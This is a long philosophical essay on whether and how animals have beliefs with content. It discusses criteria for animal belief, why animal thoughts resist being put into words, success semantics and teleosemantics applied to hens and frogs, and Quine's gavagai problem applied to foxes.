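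They argue against the premise that specific attributions are never justified, on the grounds that we don't ask for exact content when we explain what people do. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. This explains the tears even if Davy doesn't know his teacher's name. And if a belief's content depends on all the believer's other beliefs, no two people ever believe exactly the same thing, yet we still explain one another's actions well.

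Davy's case doesn't quite answer Stich's argument. There is an exact report of what Davy thinks, perhaps that his teacher is too strict, and his mother has only chosen different words. The complaint about Fido was that there is no such report. Stich also required only a large overlap in beliefs, not identical ones. So Starzak and Newen need to show that animals share enough with us, and they appeal to abilities that human infants and many animals have in common, such as keeping track of objects and recognising their properties. They add that we already adjust how we read a belief report to suit the believer. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, nobody assumes she knows what an uncle is, but the report explains why she starts painting him a picture.

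They also reject the other premise, because they think we can tell that an animal has beliefs before we know what it believes. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay indoors to avoid skin cancer, so we can't predict what he will do from the belief alone. An ant that detects oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries the body out of the nest and does nothing else with the information. The piping plover, which fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, is a harder case because it can learn that particular people are harmless. Learning changes what the bird classes as a predator, but it still does only one thing with the information that a predator is approaching its nest, which is to fake the broken wing.

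Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* sets out the philosophers' proposal as four criteria:

1. The animal has information about the world that does not simply set off an automatic reaction, as the sight of a passing insect makes a frog snap.
2. It can use the same information flexibly, by combining it with different motives. Scrub jays tend to eat food when they are hungry and hide it when they are not.
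3. The information has an internal structure, so that the animal can process parts of it separately. Rats can learn that a certain kind of food is in a certain place at a certain time.
4. The animal can recombine the parts in new ways and act on the result. In an eight-armed maze, rats learned that ordinary food in one arm in the morning meant chocolate in another arm at midday.

Starzak and Newen also require sensitivity to new evidence. All their criteria come in degrees, so they call states more or less belief-like, even within one animal. A vervet monkey's recognition of an eagle is closely tied to one kind of escape, but the monkey can use what it knows about social relations in many different ways.

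These criteria are better at showing whether an animal has beliefs than at showing what it believes. In experiments by Nicola Clayton, scrub jays hid worms and peanuts. If they were hungry soon afterwards, they went to the worms, which they prefer. Once enough time had passed for the worms to go bad, they went to the peanuts. Starzak says the best explanation is that the birds believe the worms have spoiled. But a bird with no idea of spoiling would also go to the peanuts if it took worms of that age to be not worth the trip. The change in where the jays look is good evidence that they have structured information about what they hid, where and when, but it does not support one description of their belief over the other.

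Glock's reply depends on how much it takes to have a concept. If having the concept of a bone requires knowing about skeletons, Fido doesn't have it, but neither does a two-year-old who gnaws on chop bones, and we readily say that she thinks there is one under the table. She will learn more later and Fido won't, but it is hard to see how what she learns at school could determine what she thinks now. If it is enough to recognise bones and respond to them suitably, both have a concept of a sort. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock finds it incongruous to attribute even simple thoughts to animals, because the words we use have conceptual connections that go beyond anything in the animal's behaviour. On this view, the word "bone" is connected with skeletons even when we don't intend the connection. That is a reason to be careful about what we infer from a report of an animal's thought,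 but the report can still be roughly right.

### Beck's four explanations

In "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), Beck takes it for granted that animals have thoughts with contents, and asks why we are so bad at putting them into words. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, sets out the four explanations he considers:

- Researchers have not had enough time.
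- Animals can't tell us what they think.
- The contents of their thoughts are strange to us.
- Their thoughts have a different format from our sentences.

Beck rejects the first because we have learned a great deal about animal cognition from forty years of research without getting any closer to sentences that capture its contents. He rejects the second because speech is only one kind of evidence. We can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples by asking her or by repeatedly offering her both. Language also doesn't always help. Beck writes in his 2019 essay that after researchers taught the chimpanzee Sarah a rudimentary language, the puzzle about what she was thinking became a puzzle about what her words meant.

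Beck argues against the explanation that animals' thoughts are hard to put into words because their contents are strange to us. He points out that people can master strange contents, as when a physics student comes to understand "inertia" or a scholar learns to use Aristotle's term *eudaimonia* in explaining his ethics. He also cites the psychologist Susan Carey's evidence that people and some other species share early representations of objects, agents and the like. Carey calls these representations core cognition. We find them hard to put into words too, even though they are our own.

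The remaining explanation is the format of the thought. Beck follows the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine in holding that we translate sentences largely by translating their words. Someone who knows no German can work out "Schnee ist weiss" because "Schnee" and "weiss" turn up in other sentences that German speakers accept or reject. If an animal's thoughts have no parts that match our words, we have nothing from which to start translating them. Describing the thought in minute detail would not help. A list giving the colour of each of thousands of pixels could specify the Mona Lisa well enough for someone to reproduce it, but would not state what the painting depicts, which is a smiling woman. The psychologists' list for Fido seems to be a description of this kind.

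The 2019 essay's evidence that animals don't think in anything like sentences is that even animals trained in language, such as Sarah, never acquire the syntax that three-year-olds pick up easily. This evidence is weak because, if Fodor is right about inner codes, an ape might think in one and still be very bad at learning a human language.

Danón accepts that format causes some of the difficulty but thinks that Beck dismissed strange contents too quickly. She uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between expressing a content and describing it. For example, scholars describe what Aristotle's *psyche* means with glosses, footnotes and long paraphrases, but there may still be no modern word or phrase that expresses it, after far more than forty years of trying. She argues that a content of core cognition can be familiar, in the sense that we have it too, and still differ from the contents our words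 express.

She also finds that the comparison with the Mona Lisa fails. "Woman" is much too general to capture the painting, but it applies exactly, because the painting depicts a woman. Even general words misdescribe what animals think. When Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played a young vervet monkey's screams from a hidden loudspeaker, its mother looked towards the sound or approached it, and the other females looked at the mother. If we say the other females thought "She is its mother", we bring in the idea of giving birth. "They are related" is more general, but it brings in ties of blood. A vaguer phrase such as "those two go together" avoids this, but it would apply equally to a youngster and its playmates. Danón concludes that our words sometimes fail because the animal's thought has a different format, and sometimes because it groups or presents things differently.

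Crelier (2020) uses Dennett's distinction to argue, against Beck, that we can express animals' thoughts in our language. He holds that progress in research on animal cognition presupposes that we can. But much of that progress seems to require only describing the thoughts from outside, as the list for Fido does.

### Analogue magnitudes

The way many animals judge quantities is better evidence for a format unlike sentences. An analogue magnitude is an inner state that stands for a quantity by growing with it, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. Researchers infer such states from a pattern of errors. How well an animal tells two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference.

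Suppose that a pigeon has to peck at whichever of two panels shows more dots. Its inner state for *n* dots is *n* on average but varies from one occasion to the next, with a typical spread (a standard deviation) of 0.2 × *n*. The pigeon goes wrong when the state for the smaller number happens to come out larger than the state for the bigger one. If the two states vary independently and follow the usual bell curve, its success with a smaller number *a* and a larger number *b* depends on the gap between them divided by their combined spread:

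(*b* − *a*) ÷ (0.2 × √(*a*² + *b*²))

For 4 and 8, the gap divided by the combined spread is 4 ÷ 1.79, or about 2.24, so the pigeon chooses correctly about 99% of the time. For 16 and 20, the gap is also 4, but the combined spread is 5.12. The ratio is 0.78, and the pigeon chooses correctly only 78% of the time.

| Dots on the two panels | Difference | Ratio | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 1:2 | 99% |
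| 8 and 16 | 8 | 1:2 | 99% |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 4:5 | 78% |
| 16 and 20 | 4 | 4:5 | 78% |

The figures are invented, but animals do show this kind of pattern, and not only when they judge what they see. Kirschhock and Nieder (2023) trained crows to produce set numbers of pecks and found the same effects that appear in judgements of how many things there are. They suggest that one system underlies both abilities. A creature that counted accurately would do equally well on every row of the table.

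What does the pigeon's state represent when it sees 16 dots? "There are sixteen dots" looks too exact, since on the same assumptions the pigeon would tell 16 from 17 only 58% of the time. "There are about sixteen dots" seems closer, but it describes an approximation to a number that the pigeon may have no way of thinking about. Researchers disagree about whether such states stand for whole numbers only or for fractions too. Beck, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, has used pigeons' comparisons of quantities to argue that some content is nonconceptual. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* replies that pigeons probably lack concepts of number but could have "numerical-ish" concepts, which represent amount. (Part of that dispute is about whether the states meet Evans's Generality Constraint.)

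The errors don't show that the content is vague, in the sense that no fact settles which quantity the state stands for. A kitchen scale with a loose spring may give a slightly different weight each time we weigh the same bag of flour, though each reading is definite. Some theorists think of analogue magnitudes in this way, with exact contents and a spread that reflects how confident the animal can be. Others think the content itself is blurred. Both views are compatible with the choices in the table, so we would need some other reason to prefer one.

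If the contents are exact, they are hard to put into words for the reason Glock described. "Seventeen" may pick out the right quantity on a given occasion, but it also implies that the number is odd, is prime and comes after sixteen, all of which may mean nothing to a pigeon. We could describe the pigeon's state completely, giving its average and spread, and still have no sentence that expresses what the pigeon thinks.

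Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, argues that when we perceive magnitudes, the analogue format of our perceptual states helps to explain why they have analogue contents. If the same is true of pigeons, Danón's two sources of difficulty will sometimes coincide, because a difference in format will produce a difference in content. Content can still differ when the format is the same, as in Danón's example of a physics teacher and a pupil who both think about time in a sentence-like format but mean different things by "time".

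Beck's comparison with the Mona Lisa shows how a definite thought could resist being put into words. There are many ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows one of them, so a sentence saying that she smirks slyly is less definite than the picture. Fido's thought about the bone may be like that. But a thought isn't definite just because its format differs from a sentence's. A blurred photograph differs from a sentence in format as much as a sharp one does, and it is less definite than the sharp one. To know whether Fido is mistaken about the soya fake, or whether it counts as the sort of thing he was after, we would have to know what makes his state about one class of things and not another. We can't learn that from the list of properties or from an account of the state's format.

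## Fixing the content of beliefs by the success of actions

The psychologists who drew up the list for Fido asked what sets off his belief about the bone. Success semantics looks instead at the actions a belief causes, and takes its content to be the condition under which those actions would get the believer what it wants. If Fido wants marrow, digging up the plastic fake does not get him what he wants, because it contains none. On this view his belief was false, even though the fake has every property on the list.

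### From Ramsey's chicken to Bermúdez's definitions

The idea goes back to Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927). In his half, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that we can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous and mean only that it avoids such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. He suggested that this behaviour is related to poison because it is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. Any actions that are useful exactly when *p* is true "might be called a belief that p", and the belief is true when the actions are useful.

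Ramsey did not develop the suggestion. He said an exact analysis would be very difficult, and turned to beliefs that people express in words. J. T. Whyte developed it into a general theory in 1990. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) quotes Whyte's formula, on which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and desire would together cause fulfils that desire. Ramsey treated the chicken's belief as part of its behaviour, whereas Whyte treated belief as a state that combines with desires to produce behaviour.

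The word "any" is important because a single action can succeed under several different conditions. Someone who believes that there is water in the kettle will switch it on if she wants tea, and tip it over a plant pot if she wants to water the plant. Tipping it would also work if the kettle held cold tea, but switching it on would not. The content of her belief is the condition that makes all such actions succeed.

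José Luis Bermúdez adapted the theory for animals and infants in his book *Thinking without Words*. His version, which Bermúdez (2003), in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Toward an Ontology*, presents, has two parts:

- The content of a belief is its utility condition. This is the state of affairs that would have to hold for the creature to satisfy the desires that the belief works with.
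- The content of a desire is its satisfaction condition. This is the state of affairs that would, in the right way, end the behaviour that the desire causes.

The words "in the right way" are needed because a blow to the head would also end a hungry animal's search for food, even though the animal does not want to be hit.

Bermúdez offers this as a theory of belief in creatures without language, not in people. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, describes his strategy as recycling a theory that is probably too limited for our thoughts, by asking whether it fits a creature whose thinking is limited in the same way. Dutkowska (2015), in *Epistemologiczno-eksplanacyjny wymiar problemu niejęzykowych myśli w koncepcji José Luisa Bermúdeza*, lists the advantages he hopes to gain. An observer can work out a utility condition without knowing anything about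 the creature's inner representations. A creature could also have a caterpillar and poison in mind at the same time without thinking that the caterpillar is poisonous, so a theory that starts from the parts of a thought has to explain what joins them. Bermúdez avoids this problem by starting from whole thoughts, but a utility condition does not by itself show what parts a belief has, or whether it has any.

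### Working out what a hen believes

Suppose a hen lives in a yard with green caterpillars and striped ones. She once ate a striped one and became ill. Now she eats the green ones, but walks past the striped ones and looks for food elsewhere. We want to know what she believes about a striped caterpillar in front of her.

First, we identify what she wants. She stops scratching and pecking when she has eaten enough, so she presumably wants food, and we assume for now that she also wants not to be ill. Second, we identify what the belief makes her do given these desires, which is to leave the caterpillar and look elsewhere. Finally, we ask under what condition this would get her what she wants.

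The last step has a problem. If she leaves the caterpillar alone, it will not make her ill, whether or not it is poisonous. So if we consider only her desire not to be ill, her action succeeds whatever the caterpillar is like, and her belief has no real content. We also have to count her hunger and compare what she did with what she could have done, because if the caterpillar is harmless, she has missed a meal. Ramsey's word "useful" naturally covers this comparison, but it is less clear that "satisfied" does.

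Once we make the comparison, we can test some candidates for what she believes:

| What she might believe about the caterpillar | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is striped | It is striped but harmless | Ruled out, because leaving it costs her a meal |
| It contains a certain toxin | It contains a different toxin that is just as harmful | Ruled out, because leaving it still serves her |
| It is not worth eating | It is a harmless, empty husk | Still standing, because leaving it costs her nothing |
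| It is poisonous to hens | None | Still standing |
| It would make a hen ill | None | Still standing |

The first row shows the main advantage over the list for Fido. The hen avoids caterpillars when she sees stripes, but her belief is not about stripes, so she can be wrong about a striped caterpillar. The third row shows why it matters that a belief combines with several desires. Suppose she has chicks, wants them to stay well, and drives them away from striped caterpillars. Driving them away from an empty husk would be pointless, so "not worth eating" no longer fits everything she does. The last two candidates describe the same condition in different words, and nothing she could do would fit one but not the other.

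All this depends on the chicken wanting not to be ill, but Ramsey's own description mentions only unpleasant experiences. If she wants to avoid a nasty taste, a tasteless poison would not frustrate that desire, and her belief would be that the caterpillar tastes nasty.

### Fodor's salted peanuts

Jerry Fodor reviewed Bermúdez's book for the London Review of Books in 2003 and objected to its definition of what a desire is for. Getting food ends your hunger, but you may keep scrounging for food because you also want to hoard some. Fodor argued that a desire's satisfaction condition is at best what would end the desire, not what would end the behaviour.

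Even Bermúdez's definition faces an objection that critics made to the American psychologist Clark Hull, who suggested around 1950 that a drive is something whose satisfaction ends the behaviour it causes. Their example was salted peanuts. A desire for salted peanuts is a desire to eat them, but eating them makes you want more, so you keep eating. On Bermúdez's definition, you seem to have wanted whatever finally stopped you, such as an empty bowl or a stomach ache.

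Bermúdez could reply that the eater has a separate desire for each peanut. Eating one peanut ends the reaching for it, and then a new desire starts. That gives the right answer, but an observer sees one long bout of eating, and we can't use the definition to divide it up unless we already know that the desires are for peanuts. He could also say that a stomach ache does not end the eating in the right way. But if the right way means giving the eater what she wanted, the definition is circular.

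The hen's desire not to be ill is a harder case for the definition. She is well the whole time she is avoiding striped caterpillars, and being well does not make her stop. Her detour ends when she gets past the caterpillar, so by the definition getting past it is all she wants. The same problem arises for any desire to keep things as they are. For example, a bird sits on its eggs to keep them warm, but their being warm does not make it get up. Fodor's suggestion to look at what ends the desire, rather than what ends the behaviour, does not help here, because the hen goes on wanting to be well while she is well.

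Fodor also thought that Bermúdez should not have been looking for operational definitions, which specify what evidence shows that a creature has a given thought. Fodor replied that scientific theories don't usually provide these. The Big Bang theory did not include a way to confirm it, and there may be no way to test string theory, but that has no bearing on whether strings exist. Similarly, animals may think in an inner language even if we never find out how to read it.

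This is a good objection to demanding criteria, but success semantics can survive without them. We can treat it as a claim about what makes the hen's belief a belief about poison, which could be true even if we never discovered what she wants. Fodor needs some claim of this kind too. If there is a sentence in the hen's head, something must make it a sentence about poison and not about stripes, and the hypothesis that she thinks in sentences does not say what. (Fodor had a separate theory about this, which appeals to what causes a symbol and not to the success of actions.)

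### Fixing beliefs and desires together

A belief's content depends on the desires it combines with. The content of many desires also seems to depend on beliefs, in that what someone wants is what her actions would bring about if her beliefs were true. On their own, these two principles allow too many combinations of belief and desire. We assumed that the hen wants to stay well and believes that the striped caterpillars would make her ill and the green ones would not. Suppose instead that she wants to be ill, and believes that the green ones would make her ill and the striped ones would not. She would behave in exactly the same way, and the two principles do not favour either account.

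The theory can allow beliefs and desires to depend on each other, just as two equations with two unknowns can have a single solution even though neither equation has one alone. But the theory needs at least a few desires whose content does not depend on beliefs.

Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, explains how Whyte tried to specify what fulfils a desire. In 1921 Bertrand Russell had proposed that a desire is for whatever ends it. But a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end a burning ambition. Whyte therefore added that what fulfils a desire also reinforces the action that led to it. If you want chocolate and find some in the fridge, getting it ends the desire and makes you more likely to go to the fridge the next time you want chocolate. Sour milk may take away your appetite, but it won't make you more likely to drink sour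 milk the next time you are hungry.

Whyte called the desires that fit this account basic. Their contents would fix the contents of the beliefs they combine with, and those belief contents would fix the contents of all other desires. A desire to be cremated is not basic, because its fulfilment comes too late to reinforce anything. The account also determines what the hen wants. Being ill made her less likely to eat striped caterpillars, so illness was not what she wanted.

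Chandler argues that the last stage cannot work, because to find out a belief's content we need to know the content of every desire it could combine with. A belief that combines only with basic desires can't help us work out the content of other desires. If it also combines with non-basic desires, we can't work out its content until we know what those desires are for.

This is a serious problem for a theory of human belief, but not obviously for Bermúdez's. If all the hen's desires are basic, the last stage is unnecessary. Reinforcement also helps with the peanuts, because eating them sends you back to the bowl and finding it empty does not. But we would have to drop the requirement that satisfying a desire ends it.

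The harder problem is that a good imitation can reinforce behaviour just as well as the real thing. Whyte recognised that imitation cherries might end someone's desire for real cherries and make her more likely to return to the same stall. He suggested asking what would still end and reinforce the desire if her perception were better. But we would need to know which improvements matter, and it is hard to see how we could decide that without assuming what she wants. If the soya fake ends Fido's craving and he digs in the same place next week, the simple version of the theory implies that he got what he wanted and made no mistake, which leaves nothing to support the assumption that he was after marrow.

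A defender could accept this result and say that the simplest desires are for sensations, so the hen wants to feel full and not to feel sick. This avoids the problem about imitations, because anything that makes her feel full gives her what she wants. But it also changes what she believes, because her avoidance is now useful if eating the caterpillar would make her feel sick, and poison matters only as one possible cause of that feeling.

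### When the belief is true and the action fails

Whyte's claim that a true belief guarantees success is too strong. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard and goes to get them, but the door is locked. Her action could also fail because another of her beliefs is false, such as her belief about where the kitchen is.

Success semantics can handle false beliefs, the easier problem, by considering many actions at once, like a set of simultaneous equations. Her belief about the cookies combines with some beliefs when she fetches them and with others when she tells a visitor where they are. Its content is the condition that must hold for each action to succeed when the other beliefs involved are true.

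The locked door is harder, because she may have no beliefs about it. Whyte's solution was that everyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If this is a belief that people need in order to act, there is probably no such belief, because not expecting obstacles is different from expecting that there are none, and people often act when they think they only have a chance of succeeding. If instead we define it as whatever further belief would guarantee success, true beliefs guarantee success by definition and the theory is uninformative.

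Nanay gives up the guarantee and restricts the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that directly guide a movement. To pick up an apple, you have to represent its position, size and weight. Getting these right makes you more likely to succeed, whatever you believe. Such states are not beliefs. Someone who puts on goggles that shift everything to the left will at first miss when she throws a ball at a basket, but will improve with practice. After she takes them off, she has to learn again. Nanay argues that her beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while she relearns, and only the state that guides her throw changes.

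Nanay defines the content of such a state as whatever makes the action it guides more likely to succeed, regardless of what else is in the agent's mind. This definition seems too broad. You are more likely to succeed in picking up an apple if it does not explode when you touch it, but the state that guides your hand does not represent that. A state that guides the hen's beak may represent where a caterpillar is and how big it is, but it does not represent whether the caterpillar is poisonous, so although Nanay's theory applies to animals, it does not explain the belief in Ramsey's example. In 2018, González de Prado Salas argued in *Still Unsuccessful* that the problems of success semantics remained unsolved.

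### The frog and the fly

According to teleosemantics, a state's content is fixed by what the state is for. A heart is for pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Similarly, evolution or learning can give an inner state the function of guiding behaviour in certain conditions, and the state is false when those conditions don't hold. The hen's state acquired its function through learning, when one bad meal caused her response to stripes to control what she eats.

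*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* groups some forms of teleosemantics with success semantics, because both appeal to a representation's role in coordinating successful action. The resemblance is clearest in what Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, calls the most influential approach to animal signals. On this approach, a signal represents the condition that must hold for the receiver's response to be beneficial. That is close to what Ramsey said about the chicken. But benefit here depends on survival and reproduction, not on what the animal wants, so we don't need to know its desires first.

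The two theories can therefore disagree. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy. The reinforcement theory implies that the rats get what they want. But if the craving for sweet things evolved because it led animals to energy-rich food, the evolutionary theory implies that saccharin does not satisfy it.

The usual test case for teleosemantics is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. In its pond these are nearly always flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. The frog's state has only one function, to make it snap, so it is much simpler than the hen's belief and perhaps not a belief at all. It still misrepresents the pellet if it means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

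Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether frogs represent flies or small dark moving things. Ancestral frogs survived because they snapped at flies, but it is equally true that they survived because they snapped at small dark moving things, since the two were almost always the same in their ponds.

One reply is that the two facts explain different things. Small dark moving things fed the frogs only because they were food, and a frog in a pond full of moving pellets would starve. Ruth Millikan therefore looks at what snapping and swallowing need in order to feed the frog, and holds that the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looked at what the frog's visual system evolved to detect, and concluded that the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it on Millikan's view but not on Neander's.

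So teleosemantics removes the ambiguity only if we first decide whose job counts, and each choice has a drawback. Millikan's choice makes sense of error in the same way as success semantics, which ruled out stripes because stripes alone are no reason to leave a caterpillar. But it also faces a version of the locked-door problem. Snapping is beneficial only if there is food there, the food is free of poison, and no heron is standing nearby. It is implausible that the frog's state represents all of this. Withrington argues that the benefit-based approach to signals gives implausible contents when taken alone, and proposes combining it with something else. Neander's choice keeps content close to what the frog can detect, but it implies that a frog that swallows pellets until it starves has made no mistake.

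Even if we could settle that dispute and knew exactly what the hen wants, we could still describe her belief in several ways. We could say she believes that there is a poisonous caterpillar on the leaf, that there is some poisonous caterpillar-stuff on it, or that it is poisonously caterpillarish there, as we say that it is foggy in the valley. The first description picks out an object, the second a quantity of stuff, and the third a feature of a place. Leaving the leaf alone is useful in exactly the same circumstances on all three, and they also describe the same history of learning, so we can't use either theory to choose between them.

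Bermúdez accepts that existing versions of success semantics leave a significant problem of indeterminacy, and thinks we first need to find out what kinds of thing a creature can think about. Bermúdez (2003) says in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation* that even this would be only a first stage, because a creature can apprehend the same state of affairs in many ways. To learn whether the hen thinks of the caterpillar as an object, we would have to test whether she expects it to behave like one, for instance by staying in one piece when it crawls behind a leaf.

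## What it takes to think about objects rather than features of a scene

Success semantics leaves open whether the hen thinks of the caterpillar as an object. Quine found a similar problem with human speech. He thought only grammar could settle what speakers are talking about, and the hen has no grammar.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) describes a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". If he finds that speakers accept "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view and reject it otherwise, he knows when to say it, but not what the word applies to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because nobody can point at a rabbit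 without also pointing at a part and a stage of it. According to *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference*, Quine argued at least four times that no behavioural evidence favours rabbits over the other candidates.

Before a linguist can test whether gavagais are rabbits or rabbit parts, he has to translate the words that make up the speakers' system of reference, as the encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains. Suppose he points at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes should mean that gavagais are rabbits, and a no that they are rabbit parts. But the phrase he takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same animal as", and then a yes would fit rabbit parts too. He could also ask how many gavagais there are, since one rabbit has many parts, but he would have to translate that question first as well. Quine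 concluded that different translations of the whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact makes one of them the right one. We don't notice the problem in our own language because we take its grammar of identity, plurals and counting for granted, and within the language that grammar settles that "rabbit" applies to rabbits.

A fox that hunts rabbits has no such grammar. We can't ask it whether this rabbit is the same as that one, and it eats or goes hungry in the same circumstances whether it thinks of rabbits, rabbit parts or stages of rabbits. Quine also had a more direct reason to doubt that a creature without language thinks about objects. He held that "conceptualization on any considerable scale is inseparable from language", and that children come to think about objects by learning grammar. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require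 the child to reconceptualize the world?*, quotes his suggestion that a toddler uses "Mama", "red" and "water" in the same way, each time to remark that more of something has appeared. On his account, the toddler's word "bottle" does not yet divide its reference, which means that it applies to bottle in general, as "water" applies to water, and not to each bottle separately. She learns to divide reference by working out words such as "same" and "another" together, adjusting each to the others.

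The argument about translation does not support this account of children. If the linguist can reinterpret "same", so can anyone who interprets the child after she has learned the word. Learning it therefore does not determine whether she thinks about rabbits or rabbit stages, and the argument gives no reason to treat speakers and foxes differently. To deny that the fox thinks about objects of any kind, Quine needs the separate claim that it can't think of anything as one thing, distinct from others and the same over time.

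### "Rabbit here", as in "raining here"

In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described what thought without objects might be like. When we say "It is raining here", we mean that a feature, rain, is present at a place, not that some thing is doing the raining. Strawson called this feature-placing, and suggested that we can imagine doing the same with things we normally count. A creature that thought in this way would register "rabbit here" as we register "raining here".

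Such a creature could learn that rabbit goes with food and that more rabbit goes with more food, and it could register rabbit on the left and rabbit on the right at once. It could also recognise rabbits by their shape. Two reviewers of Carey's paper thought this last ability was impossible, on the grounds that nobody can represent a shape without representing an individual that has it. Carey answers that we tell spaghetti from macaroni by the shape of the pieces, but think of both pastas as kinds of stuff. The perceptual system has to pick out the pieces, but the concept does not apply to them one by one.

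A feature-placer could not think of this rabbit as opposed to another just like it. Suppose a fox comes across two rabbits that look the same and bites the one on the left, but it escapes. The wound doesn't show, but it will make that rabbit easier to catch. The rabbits then run past each other and stop, so that the bitten one is now on the right. For a feature-placer nothing has changed, since there is still rabbit on the left and rabbit on the right. A fox that thinks about objects can go for the rabbit on the right because that is the one it bit. A feature-placer also could not be mistaken about whether the rabbit that leaves a burrow is the one that went in, since it has no thoughts about which rabbit it is.

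If the fox chose correctly by following the path along which the rabbit-feature moved, it would be treating the feature on the right as a continuation of the one it bit, and it is hard to see how this would differ from thinking that it is the same rabbit. So what the fox can do depends on whether it thinks about objects or only places features, but doesn't seem to depend on whether it thinks about rabbits or rabbit stages.

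Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel (2020), in *Coming from a world without objects*, argue that human infants at first think only about features. To treat something as the same object when its appearance changes, they say, a child needs a system of places and times that does not depend on how things look. They think children acquire one by learning "this" and "that", or "here" and "there". I may call something "this" while you call it "that" from across the room, so a child who masters both words has to understand that they can refer to the same thing, and that this thing is not a feature. They add that infants tend to generalise what an adult tells them about one object to everything that looks like it, as we would expect if infants could not refer to a particular object.

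This describes one way a child might come to think about objects, but it does not show that it is the only way. They also say that a creature can have a concept of identity by behaving in accordance with the rules for it, without representing them. By that standard, a fox that reliably went for the rabbit it had bitten would plausibly have the concept, even though foxes don't learn the words "this" and "that".

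### Evans and the white rabbit

The British philosopher Gareth Evans replied to Quine in "Identity and Predication" (1975) by trying out the rival translations on longer expressions. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out the main objection. Suppose that "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, and that speakers accept "white gavagai" for a white rabbit but not for a brown rabbit with a white foot. We now have to say what "white" applies to:

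- If it applies to white things, the brown rabbit's foot is both white and a rabbit part, so speakers should accept "white gavagai" for the brown rabbit.
- If it applies to parts of white rabbits, "white gavagai" comes out right, but "white house" does not.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, both phrases work for white rabbits and white houses. But the toes on the white foot are parts of a white thing, so the brown rabbit counts as white again.

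Fodor added a similar case, in which "rabbit" and "ear" both apply to undetached parts. A rabbit's ear would then be both a rabbit and an ear, but nothing is both. Evans argued that translating "rabbit" as "rabbit stage" cannot be made to work for the past tense. Williams finds the published replies to this argument convincing. We can say that a present stage "was running" if an earlier stage, related to it in the right way, was running.

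Williams then builds rival interpretations of a fairly rich fragment of English, on which "rabbit" applies to rabbit stages or to undetached rabbit parts. Evans had conceded that he could not rule out every such proposal. According to Williams, Evans's more basic principle was that a theory of meaning should be simple. Evans derived from this the idea that a word should apply to things whose boundaries in space and time the speakers are sensitive to. His argument therefore implies that interpretations using stages or parts are more complicated, but it does not exclude them.

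Evans's point about boundaries, which he made about sentences, also suggests a test for animals. One scene contains a white rabbit and a brown rabbit huddled together, and another contains a single large rabbit that is half white and half brown. The two scenes might contain equal amounts of white, brown and rabbit. A dog trained to bark at white rabbits should bark at the pair but not at the single rabbit. It would have to notice where one rabbit stops and the next begins, which it could not learn by adding up the features of the scene. The dog should also pass the test with other colours and other animals, because a single detector for white rabbits might give the same result. Even then, the test would count only against feature-placing. Someone who thinks the dog represents rabbit parts could still say that it barks at parts belonging to an all-white rabbit.

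### Bermúdez and the principles that bodies obey

Bermúdez wants to show how a creature without language divides its world into bounded individuals. He proposes that bodies obey certain general principles, and that a creature thinks about bodies if its behaviour is sensitive to those principles.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed principles of this kind based on experiments with infants. *Core Physical Knowledge and the Marks of Thought* lists three. Objects exist continuously and move on connected paths, they keep their connectedness and boundaries as they move, and they affect one another's motion only if they touch. A creature sensitive to the first should look for a rabbit along the path it took behind a hedge. A creature sensitive to the second should expect the whole rabbit to come when it pulls on the ear, but should not expect the same of a heap of sand when it pulls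 on a handful. We can also check what happens when something breaks the principles. For example, Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues tested whether infants lose track of a quantity when they see a single object split in two.

These principles can be rewritten to suit Quine's candidates, although as stated they seem to rule them out. A momentary stage does not last long enough to move along a path, and an undetached ear isn't a bounded thing in the required sense because it has no boundary where it joins the head. But the fox might expect that each rabbit stage will be followed by another one close by, or that the parts attached to this ear will stay attached. Both expectations are true, and both would lead the fox to do the same things as expectations about a whole rabbit. So Bermúdez's test can separate bodies from stuffs and features, but it favours rabbits over stages only because "it will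 come out the other side" is a simpler thing to expect.

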